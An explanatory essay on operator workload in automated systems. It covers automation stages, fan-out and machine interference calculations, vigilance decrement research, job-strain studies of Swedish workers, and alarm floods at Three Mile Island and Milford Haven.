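To see where extra mental load could come from, it helps to divide a task into stages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, use four. This invented example applies them to a tank that is filling too fast:

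| Stage | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator walks round and reads the gauges | Sensors send the readings to a screen |
| Analysing it | The operator works out that the tank will overflow in 20 minutes | Software predicts the overflow |
| Choosing an action | The operator decides to close the inlet valve | Software selects the valve |
| Carrying it out | The operator turns a heavy wheel | A motor closes the valve |

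A designer can also partly automate a stage. At the third stage, for example, the software might suggest a valve and wait for approval, or go ahead unless the operator objects in time.

Automating only the last stage removes muscle work and leaves the thinking where it was. The operator clicks on the valve instead of turning it, but still has to notice that the tank is filling, predict the overflow and decide what to do. Push-button signalling panels had much the same effect, because signallers no longer pulled levers but still chose every route. (There are small exceptions. An operator who no longer walks to the valve may miss the sound of a failing pump on the way.)

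Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can add new demands for coordination. The operator may have to check the machine, anticipate what it will do, or look after more machines than before. These demands could explain why mental load rises even when automating the earlier stages removes some of the mental work.

The four stages describe a job better than they predict how hard it will be. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They add that the models' predictions often differ from what researchers see in real settings.

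### Checking the machine

An operator who remains responsible for a task cannot simply forget about it once a machine takes over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) makes this point about automation in general and warns against turning people into passive monitors while society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

The work added by checking depends on how the operator does it. Suppose a decision takes 30 seconds by hand and comes up 100 times a shift, or 50 minutes in total. An operator who glances at the computer's choice for 5 seconds each time spends about 8 minutes. One who makes each decision independently, then compares the two answers for 10 seconds, spends about 67 minutes, so the automation has added work. These figures are invented, but Bainbridge mentions an experiment with a similar result. Ephrath reported in a 1980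 conference talk that a system performed worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Bainbridge gives no figures from the talk.

Thorough checking may also be impossible. Bainbridge points out that firms often install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. Nobody can then verify each decision as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A designer who wants closer checking has to make the computer work at a speed and by a method that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

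Software meant to reduce an operator's workload can also add to it, because its advice takes up attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people supervise four simulated attack drones with one of four kinds of software support. One version highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. People using it became fixated on improving the schedule and then failed to notice drones that needed help, and long queues built up late in the harder sessions. A plain timeline without suggestions produced shorter queues. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak.

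### Anticipating the machine

The signallers Balfe and colleagues studied had to think ahead to control their route-setting software. A signaller who wants to hold back a freight train, for instance, needs to know whether the software is about to send it forward. This adds work because the signaller has to predict both the trains and the software.

In *Fan-out*, the computer scientists Olsen and Wood tried to measure how long a person could leave a simulated robot alone. They put robots at random places in a simulated world, gave them random goals and timed them until they arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that users often saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early. They also gave it short, simple goals because they did not trust it to solve small problems. The users were therefore attending to failures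 that had not happened yet.

People need to anticipate less when a machine is more predictable. Operators hardly had to anticipate the cable yarder's carriage because it followed a fixed route. More automation can also leave people more time to think ahead. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, presumably because they no longer had to fly by hand. But when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, they planned in less depth with the autopilot on.

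### Tending more machines

The remaining explanation is that each person looks after more equipment. In a simple case, a weaver tends a row of looms, and a loom that stops while the weaver is repairing another has to wait. Production engineers call this machine interference. Haque and Armstrong (2007), in *A survey of the machine interference problem*, describe a shift in research from models with fixed times towards models with random ones.

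Robot researchers ask how many robots one person can run at once and call the answer "fan-out". They base it on two times. Neglect time, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use as a measure of a robot's independence, is how long the robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. Cummings and Mitchell give the formula:

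fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each machine runs for 56 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While one machine runs, the operator has time to serve 14 others, so one person can tend at most 56/4 + 1 = 15 machines, working without a break. Ten machines need 40 minutes of attention an hour, or 67% of the operator's time.

How much work is left for people varies greatly with the type of machine. Olsen and Wood compare a car, which needs steering almost all the time it is moving, with a factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for days or months. A person can drive only one car at a time but can look after many of these robots.

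The limit of 15 assumes that the machines are identical and stop in turn, so that no two need attention together. It also assumes that the operator notices every stop immediately, reaches the machine instantly, always needs exactly 4 minutes and has no other duties.

Random stops make the operator's job much less orderly. The table below compares regular stops with a standard machine-interference model, in which running and repair times have the same averages but vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

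| Machines | Operator's busy time, regular stops | Average wait | Operator's busy time, random stops | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | None | 33% | 1.3 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | None | 62% | 4.2 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | None | 85% | 10.4 minutes |

With 15 machines and random stops, about three are out of action at any time, even though the operator is idle for 15% of the shift. The operator is less busy than with regular stops because machines waiting in a queue cannot stop again until they are restarted.

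The random model still assumes that machines stop independently of one another. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise bases its predictions for robot teams on assumptions of independence. A shared fault breaks this assumption. If a drop in air pressure stops six of the ten machines at once and each needs its own 4-minute repair, the sixth waits 20 minutes for the operator. One or two of the other four machines would normally stop as well during the 24 minutes that the six repairs take. The operator's average load for the day may still look comfortable. Fixing the air supply might restart all six together, but the operator first has to realise that the stops share a cause.

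Cummings and Mitchell accounted for waiting by adding the average wait to the interaction time in the formula. In the example above, an average wait of 4 minutes reduces the maximum from 15 machines to 56/8 + 1 = 8. In their drone experiment, waits reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed that a drone needed attention. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Even with that much automation, people's failure to notice when drones needed attention limited how many they could handle.

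Interaction time probably also grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. They expect choosing to take longer with more robots, and remembering to take longer when the robots' situations vary more. Operators can limit this growth by commanding robots in groups. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a doctoral thesis from the University of West Florida, found that group commands were necessary for running large numbers of robots but made it harder to observe and direct each one.

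Firms can automate without giving each person more machines. According to Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, critical missions usually still have one operator or team for each robot. This avoids the mental load of handling several robots, but adds the load of coordinating with other operators, which depends on how they work together. Kenan and colleagues had eight pairs of people use a drone and a ground robot in a simulated nuclear plant. When the partners shared a display, their average NASA-TLX workload score was 38 if they sat together and 58 if they worked apart.

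### How busy an operator can be

The fan-out limit allows an operator to be busy 100% of the time, but performance may suffer well before that. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, describe two earlier studies that found problems at around 70%. In 1978, Schmidt found that delays in air traffic control simulations rose quickly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

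In the worked example, ten machines with regular stops would keep the operator busy just under 70% of the time, and an eleventh would raise that to 73%. A firm that used 70% as its limit would stop at ten machines, two thirds of the theoretical maximum.

The 70% figure is a rule of thumb, however. Delays rise steeply in any queue as the server gets busier, even if the server never gets tired, so Schmidt's result does not necessarily mean that people's mental performance starts to fail at that point. In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, 28 people with no air traffic control experience chose speeds for simulated aircraft in bursts of work separated by rests of 7.5 to 30 seconds. The chance of an error rose in a straight line, from about 28% when people had been busy for a third of the time to about 36% when they had been busy for 90% of it, with no sudden change at 70%.

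In that experiment, busy time was always lowest just after a rest and highest at the end of a burst, so some of the extra errors may have come from going longer without a pause. Participants made many errors even when they were least busy, which suggests that the task was hard for beginners at any pace. Busy time also doesn't measure difficulty, so four minutes spent clearing a familiar jam count the same as four minutes spent on a fault nobody has seen before.

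### Bright's rival view

James Bright of Harvard Business School reached a very different conclusion 25 years before Bainbridge. In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957), he argued that there was no such thing as an automatic factory, only degrees of automation. His 1958 book *Automation and Management*, based on visits to 13 highly automated plants, set out 17 of these degrees, which he called levels of mechanization. At the lowest levels, people work by hand or with hand tools. Powered machines come next, first controlled by a person and then running through a fixed cycle. At the highest levels, a machine measures and corrects its own work, or anticipates the correction needed.

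Bright then considered what each level required of the operator. Mental effort and skill rose in the early stages of mechanization, when a worker had to set up and guide a powerful machine, but fell at higher levels as the machine began to control itself. If this is correct, automation raises mental load only temporarily, and improving the machine further should reduce it.

Later researchers doubted that the pattern was so regular. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, point out that Bright assessed several kinds of skill but had no way to combine them into a total. They also cite research that found the reverse pattern, in which jobs lost skill at first and regained it as technology advanced.

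Adler and Borys ran their own test on 1980 census data covering 20.3 million US manufacturing workers. They compared industries with more and less equipment per worker, and used wages to weight each kind of skill. In the more mechanized industries, some aspects of work were more demanding and others less, but work was slightly more demanding overall. This does not settle the matter, because the study compared different industries in a single year and did not follow any job through mechanization. Skill is also different from mental load, since a highly skilled job can be calm and a job that takes a week to learn can overload people.

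Automated work was already difficult to measure for pay purposes in the 1960s. *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, a 1963 paper, reports that older pay schemes gave automated jobs lower ratings even though workers found them more complex and responsible. It also describes a simple device that rings a bell for the maintenance man when a machine jams, so the operator no longer has to notice the jam. The device reduced the operator's mental work, but the maintenance man still had to fix the machine.

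Whether Bright's or Bainbridge's account fits better depends mostly on what happens when the machine meets a problem it cannot handle. If it stops safely and a maintenance team takes over, the operator's mental load should fall, as Bright described. If the operator has to step in and keep the process running, Bainbridge's account fits better. Bainbridge accepts that equipment should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap, but this is not possible for an aircraft in flight.

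Both could also be right, if Bright's hump describes the average load and Bainbridge's argument describes the peak. The type of process matters too. Bainbridge summarises a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators reported less workload and stress when the process was easy to control and gave coherent information, and more when it changed quickly. It did not matter whether people or automatic equipment provided the good control. If a firm uses every improvement in reliability to give each person more machines, the load may never fall.

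The work left for people also changes as machines improve. Picking up loose parts and packing them is easy for most people, and it stayed with them largely because robots could not see and grip well enough, so the leftover work has never been purely mental. If robots take over the picking and packing, the people who stay will mostly help them when they fail. Suppose a robot packs car parts with 96% success and each attempt takes 30 seconds. It fails about once in 25 attempts, or every 12.5 minutes. If each failure takes one minute of help, the fan-out formula gives a maximum of 13 robots per person. At 99% success, the maximum would be 51. A firm that assigned each operator the maximum in both cases would keep the operator just as busy, with almost four times as many robots to keep track of.

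## Why watching an automated process can be tiring

Someone who looks after reliable equipment may spend most of a shift watching it. This takes almost no physical effort and few decisions, yet people often find it exhausting. Some researchers blame the mental effort of paying attention, and others blame boredom. Swedish studies of factory work point instead to workers' lack of control over the pace.

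### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators missed signals on their screens, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out why. He replaced the screen with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. He asked people to watch it for two hours and report every double jump.

They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Their performance hardly changed after that, and they missed 28% in the last half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the work of armoured vehicle crews, describes the same early drop and slower decline. Psychologists call this decline in performance the vigilance decrement.

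*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's first paper in 1948 and reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one laboratory, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50%, within 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a supervisor who tells a tired operator to concentrate probably won't help.

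### Seeing less or reporting less

When people detect fewer signals, they may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits, which are correct detections. It measures a person's ability to tell signals from other events as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity. In this invented example, an inspector looks for faulty parts:

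| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, if more reluctant to report | 65% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Later, if less able to spot faults | 65% | 10% | 1.7 |

The inspector misses 35% of the faults in both of the later cases. If the inspector is reluctant to report faults, it might help to explain that a missed fault is far worse than a false alarm. If the problem is sensitivity, a rest or better lighting would probably help more.

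Early experiments mostly found that people became stricter about what they reported. In a 1977 review quoted by Klein and Feltmate, John Swets, one of the theory's developers, concluded that this happened consistently and that a loss of sensitivity was less likely. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 newer studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in most of them.

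Thomson and colleagues challenged this in 2016. Many modern laboratory tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When people become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall, but their false alarms can barely fall any further. The formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that has not happened. Thomson and colleagues had people watch a series of words for four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in other animals as lures. When they analysed only the responses to targets and lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared but the growing reluctance remained.

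People may also stop watching for a few seconds at a time. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lower sensitivity to signals, greater reluctance to report them, and more of these lapses. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to data from a large earlier study and found that lapses explained what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

People can grow more reluctant to report signals even when they aren't tired. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggested that people expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. An operator who finds that odd readings are nearly always harmless may likewise become slower to call one a fault.

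### The case that watching is hard work

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that the vigilance decrement occurs because watching uses mental resources faster than people can replace them. People have to keep deciding whether each event is a signal, with no chance to rest. The usual explanation had long been almost the opposite, that watching provides too little stimulation to keep people alert.

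Part of the evidence came from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which people rated vigilance tasks as high in workload, mostly because of mental demand and frustration. The ratings rose when signals were harder to see. Monotony can also raise these ratings, but looking for a faint signal is no duller than looking for a clear one, so this rise is better evidence than a high total that the tasks are mentally demanding.

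Warm and colleagues also used stress questionnaires, in which people reported feeling less engaged and more distressed after a vigilance task, particularly a difficult one. Grier and colleagues (2003) compared two versions of such a task. In the usual version, people pressed a button for each rare signal. In the other, they pressed it for every ordinary event and held back when a signal came. Supporters of the mind-wandering theory had used the second version to show people responding without thinking. Grier and colleagues found that performance declined over time in both versions, and that workload and stress were equally high.

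The third kind of evidence came from ultrasound measurements of how fast blood flows through arteries in the brain. The flow slowed, mainly on the right side, as people detected fewer signals over the course of a watch. It didn't slow in people who looked at the same display without having to detect anything. In a simulated air traffic control task, some people received a perfectly reliable warning before each signal, and their blood flow and det ​ection rate both stayed steady.

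These results link the decline to the work of detecting signals and show that sitting in front of a screen is not enough to cause it. They do not show that a resource has run out, because blood flow might also slow when people start to put in less effort, for example out of boredom.

Physiological measurements fit less well with the idea that watching is stressful. Thackray (1981), in *The Stress of Boredom and Monotony*, reviewed laboratory studies and found that boredom mostly went with a calmer body. In one study, people did a three-hour vigilance task and, on another occasion, a three-hour complex task that required both perception and movement. Their adrenaline and noradrenaline, two stress hormones, rose markedly during the complex task. During the vigilance task, which they found much more boring, these hormones either fell throughout or fell and then rose slightly. In another study,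 by Thackray and colleagues, people became slower to notice events during an hour of simulated air traffic control, while their heart rate and blood pressure fell.

These findings conflict less than they seem, because Thackray defined stress by bodily activation, whereas Warm and colleagues relied heavily on how people felt. Somebody struggling to stay awake may feel strained while their heart slows down. But a long watch does not produce the same bodily response as an emergency, even if both lead to high workload ratings.

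### What the rival explanations predict

Three explanations of the decline lead to different predictions about what should help:

| Explanation | Why performance falls | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Resources run out | Watching uses mental resources faster than people recover them | Rest, or signals that are easier to see |
| The mind wanders | The task is too dull to hold attention | Variety and interest, including a different task |
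| Capacity shrinks | Attention adjusts to low demand | Keeping demand moderate |

Helton and Russell (2015) tested the first two explanations by interrupting a monitoring task with either a complete rest or a different task. Rest restored performance better, which favours the idea that mental resources run out. If boredom were the whole problem, changing tasks should have worked about as well. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues also supports the resource explanation, because more demanding tasks produced larger losses of sensitivity.

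Still, dullness probably plays some part. Mackworth's telephone call interrupted the watch but gave little rest. Telling people their results cannot have restored their mental resources, but it may have given them a reason to care.

Some of the evidence for mind-wandering is weaker than it once seemed. Much of it comes from a test in which people watch a stream of digits and press a button for every digit except one, such as 3. Researchers have often treated a press on that digit as a sign that the person's mind had wandered. In 2024, Bedi and colleagues concluded that these errors are associated with a general readiness to press, and that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the test to measure vigilance well.

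The third explanation is malleable attentional resources theory, which Young and Stanton present in *Attention and automation*. They suggest that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a smaller workload. The operator would notice nothing wrong until demand rose above the reduced capacity.

*How low is too low?*, a chapter on the first test of the theory, describes an experiment in which 30 people drove a simulator under four conditions: manually, with a system that controlled speed and distance from the car ahead, with a system that kept them in lane, and with both systems together. The researchers measured the drivers' spare capacity with a second task, and used eye movements to see how long they looked at it.

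Some of the automation clearly lowered mental workload. Young and Stanton estimated capacity by comparing the number of correct answers drivers gave on the second task with the time they spent looking at it. When workload was lower, drivers gave fewer correct answers per second of looking, which the researchers took as evidence that capacity had shrunk.

A simpler explanation is that drivers with time to spare may be in no hurry to answer. For example, a driver might give 20 correct answers in 40 seconds of looking during manual driving and 30 in 90 seconds with automation, a drop from 0.50 to 0.33 a second. A better test would raise demand suddenly after an easy period and after a busy one, to see whether the easy period left people less able to cope. Researchers would also have to check that drivers had not lost track of the traffic, because that could produce the same delay.

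According to Klein and Feltmate, each explanation of the vigilance decrement is partly true, and several causes often operate together. Recent experiments support this view better than any single theory. There is stronger evidence that people increasingly hold back from responding, or briefly stop watching, than that they lose the ability to recognise a signal.

### Work at the machine's pace in a sawmill

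In 1974, Gunn Johansson and colleagues collected data at a sawmill in northern Sweden. Johansson recalls in *Workplace stress* that Scandinavian trade unions were then criticising conditions in mechanised industry and calling for better evidence to guide reforms.

Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström (1978) compared two groups of workers at the mill. The 14 workers in the "high-risk" group sawed, edged and graded timber. They had to make fast, correct decisions about one piece after another at the machine's pace. The other ten did repairs and maintenance, mostly at their own pace. Both groups worked shifts and earned piece rates that depended on their group's output.

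The researchers took urine samples from the workers four times a day, both at work and on a day at home, and asked them to rate their mood and alertness. In the high-risk group, adrenaline was already about twice its home level in the first sample of the working day, and it kept rising. In the other group, it peaked in the morning at about one and a half times the home level and then fell. The high-risk workers also reported more boredom and tension and had more illness in their past.

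The rise at the end of the shift stands out because people would normally be starting to wind down then. But the study included only 24 people, and the groups differed in much more than pace. Thackray points out that the high-risk workers were isolated, could not swap jobs and did more hazardous work, so the study cannot show the effect of monotony alone. Johansson and colleagues knew this and called their conclusions tentative.

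We can also learn little from the sawmill about people with almost nothing to do, because the graders' job combined too much work for the time available with too little variety. *Workload* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, calls the first problem "quantitative overload" and the second "qualitative underload".

### Who controls the work

Sociologist Robert Karasek offered a way to explain why the graders might suffer more than the repair workers. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, argued that the effect of a demanding job depends on "decision latitude", meaning how much say people have over their work and how much they can use their skills. The two dimensions produce four kinds of job. The examples here are rough placements of jobs discussed so far:

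| | Little control | A lot of control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demand** | High strain: sawmill grader | Active: sawmill repair worker |
| **Low demand** | Passive: operator who only watches a screen | Low strain: operator who plans an easy run at leisure |

Karasek tested the model with national surveys from Sweden and the United States and found that strain was greatest where heavy demands came with little control. He used "mental strain" to mean symptoms such as exhaustion and depression, which last longer than a task's immediate effects. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) adds anxiety and physical illness to the harms the model predicts.

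If the model is right, a quiet control room is unlikely to be the most stressful place to work, because demand is low most of the time. Losing skills and initiative is the greater danger in a passive job. The model also implies that a firm could make automated work less stressful by letting operators decide more for themselves, without changing their workload.

Laboratory experiments isolate control over pace more cleanly than the sawmill study did. Steptoe and Pollard (2011), in *Selected Acute Physiological Outcomes*, describe research in which people did tasks either at their own pace or at one set by somebody else. Blood pressure and heart rate rose more when they could not set the pace. The number of tasks per minute was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference.

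Evidence from hormones is less supportive. According to one theory, lack of control distresses people and so raises cortisol, another stress hormone. Steptoe and Pollard say that researchers have yet to demonstrate this in workplaces. *Neuroendocrine reactivity and recovery from work with different physical and mental demands* (2000) followed 60 Dutch men with mental, physical or mixed jobs. How much control they had over their work did not affect their stress hormones.

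*The influence of production systems on physiological responses*, a later Swedish study, examined work much like the sawmill's. Sixteen women sorted wooden slats on three production systems with different amounts of automation. The work was repetitive and required intense concentration and rapid decisions. The women's adrenaline and noradrenaline were 14% lower on the most automated system. The same women rotated between all three systems, so differences between workers cannot explain this result, though they might explain the sawmill's. Automation seems to have lowered the strain of this job, although noradrenaline also responds to physical effort.

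In a survey of 23 occupations that Thackray also discusses, machine tenders and assemblers especially disliked the monotony of their jobs and reported more anxiety, depression and physical complaints than most people. But their pulse, blood pressure and cortisol were no higher, and they had no more disease. Their jobs also offered poor support and little chance to use their skills, so boredom may not have caused the complaints.

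### Watching when little happens

After the sawmill study, Johansson and Sandén turned to control room operators, whose work is monotonous in a different way. In *Job Demands and Stress Reactions in Repetitive and Uneventful Monotony at Work*, Johansson (1989) distinguishes "repetitive" monotony, in which people do the same short task repeatedly, from "uneventful" monotony, in which they wait for something to happen. She argues that the two need different reforms. A slower machine or job rotation could help a timber grader, while an operator on a quiet night shift probably needs more to do.

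*Passive versus active operator work in automated process control*, a case study of a Swedish control centre, attributes operators' lack of stimulation and difficulty maintaining their skills to the large share of monitoring in their work. It also describes how a highly automated process can still provide a stimulating job. A single control centre cannot show how often this would work, but it suggests that automating a process does not have to make the job dull.

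Many operators find their own ways to make the job less passive. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns observed control room staff at two nuclear power plants for *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000). They found that the hard part was working out which of the many changing readings and alarms mattered, since many were meaningless, rather than spotting a faint signal when nothing else was happening.

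The operators therefore looked for information actively, using what they knew about the plant and the work under way. They also changed their surroundings to help themselves. For instance, an operator might leave a chart recorder's door open as a reminder to watch it, or change an alarm's limit so it would sound earlier.

Monitoring a plant is very different from watching a clock hand. Mackworth's participants could not investigate the clock, predict its jumps or arrange a reminder. Laboratory signals also come far more often than serious faults in a plant.

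Another difference is that many warning signs in a control room stay visible. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that the number of detections does not fall over time when signals last. Suppose an operator has a 75% chance of noticing an abnormal reading on each look at the panel. If each look is independent, the chance of noticing it within three looks is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The operator may still notice it later than they should, which matters if the process changes quickly.

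The nuclear study is also limited because observers can see how operators search for information, but not everything they miss. The reminders may also have been a way to cope with poor displays, in which case active monitoring would have taken less effort in a better control room. And operators can only search actively if they have the necessary knowledge and some freedom over how they work.

### Too little work, too much, or both in turn

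Watching an automated process can therefore tire people without overloading them. In ordinary conditions, an operator watching a slow process whose signals persist is more likely to have too little to do. When events come quickly and each one needs a decision, as for the timber graders, demand is higher and even routine work may exceed what a person can handle.

Underload can also cause mistakes without a sudden rise in workload, when the operator doesn't notice that there is a problem. On 31 January 2018, the doors of an automatically driven London Underground train trapped a passenger at Notting Hill Gate. The train dragged her along the platform and about 15 metres into the tunnel, seriously injuring her. According to ERA's briefing, investigators thought that repeating the same few actions at every stop had probably made the operator respond automatically, without consciously taking in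 signs that something was wrong.

The five-step argument depends on a different sequence, in which a long quiet period leaves the operator less able to cope with a sudden burst of work. The train with open doors at Finchley Road may have been such a case. Malleable attentional resources theory would explain why the quiet period made things worse by saying that mental capacity shrinks when there is little to do, but the driving experiment does not establish that it does. The evidence that attention drifts during a dull watch is much stronger. An operator whose attention has drifted may respond late to a fault and have less time to deal with it, even if their mental capacity has not shrunk.

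## Emergencies and the limits of what an operator can handle

The third step of the argument is that operators' work is most demanding in abnormal situations. Demand almost certainly rises, because a plant in trouble creates extra tasks. It is harder to say how much it rises and whether automation is responsible. Much of the evidence comes from alarms. Control systems log the time of each one, so investigators can see how fast information reached operators during an emergency, when nobody could have given them a questionnaire.

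### From one fault to many alarms

An alarm is a signal, usually a sound and a flashing message, that a measurement has crossed a limit and somebody needs to act. Engineers often choose these limits one measurement at a time. But pipes, heat and electricity connect the equipment, so a single fault can push many measurements over their limits. In this invented example, a pump that supplies cooling water to three distillation columns stops:

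1. An alarm sounds for the pump, followed by two more for low water pressure and low flow.
2. Vapour at the top of each column no longer condenses properly. Temperature and pressure rise in all three columns, which adds six alarms.
3. Less liquid collects in the drum below each condenser, which adds three.
4. Safety devices cut the heat to the columns, which adds another three.
5. Two readings hover around their limits. Each sounds again every 20 seconds for five minutes, which adds 30.

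One stopped pump has now produced 45 alarms. The one that identifies the cause came first and may already have scrolled off the screen.

Automatic control can make an emergency start more abruptly. When pressure rises, a controller opens a valve to bring it down, so the reading stays normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge warned that automation can "camouflage" a failure in this way until it is beyond control. Someone controlling the pressure by hand would probably have noticed that they had to keep opening the valve further.

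The operator then has only a few minutes to notice what has changed, work out why and respond. If the columns will reach a dangerous pressure in ten minutes and each alarm takes 10 seconds to read and acknowledge, the 45 alarms take seven and a half minutes. That leaves two and a half minutes to realise that the cooling water has failed and start a spare pump. Under Wickens's scoring rule, reading more messages also interferes heavily with the diagnosis.

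Silencing alarms without investigating them can save operators time, but it can also be dangerous. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1984 paper by Zwaga and Veldkamp on alarms that keep switching on and off. Operators tended to acknowledge these alarms before finding the cause, and dangerous conditions could develop in the meantime.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was running at 97% power when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down.

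The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were in the control room when the first alarm sounded. About 100 more followed within minutes. Faust later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." He said it gave them no useful information.

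Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and the operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely. Frederick testified that the level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, he shut one down and cut back the other. Water in the reactor soon began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level stayed high while the reactor was running short of water.

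The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The Commission thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but called it "seriously deficient under accident conditions".

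Overload in the first few minutes can explain only part of what went wrong, because the valve stayed open for more than two hours. In that time the crew saw that the drainpipe below the valve was unusually hot, but it had often run hot before because of a small leak. They also received an alarm for water collecting in the bottom of the reactor building. Accounts differ on whether an engineer on the telephone or a supervisor arriving for the next shift finally had the backup valve closed, but neither had been there when the crew settled on the wrong explanation.

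Three Mile Island is also an awkward example for critics of automation, because the plant would have suffered little damage if the operators had left the automatic pumps running.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and upset several of its units. Operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant back under control. One column's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept building up in the column. The liquid eventually overflowed into the pipes leading to the refinery's flare, one pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

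The usual figure, from the official investigation, is that two operators faced 275 alarms in about the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm needed just 10 seconds of attention, they would have had about 46 minutes of work and only 22 minutes between them to do it. Their workload would have been about 208% of the time available, even before they tried to work out what was wrong.

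The colours and priorities on the screen did little to help. According to the Human Factors 101 web page *Alarm management*, most of the system's 2,040 alarms appeared as "high" priority, although many were only informational.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the number of alarms as one of several failings. Others were poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for safety, and screens that gave no overview of the process. HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Stopping it earlier would have left the operators with much less to control, so their peak workload was partly the result of a choice to keep it running.

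### How many alarms one person can handle

Three documents set most of the limits that industry uses. EEMUA 191 is guidance from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart.

In normal operation, EEMUA recommends fewer than one alarm every 10 minutes for each operator, and IEC 62682 treats one every 10 minutes as acceptable. After something goes wrong, both set the limit at fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes, according to the *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). ISA-18.2 recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of the time in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. In practice, a flood usually starts when there are more than 10 alarms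 in 10 minutes. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* counts it as over only when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes.

EEMUA calls 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes "hard to cope with". Above 100, it considers the operator very likely to stop using the alarm system.

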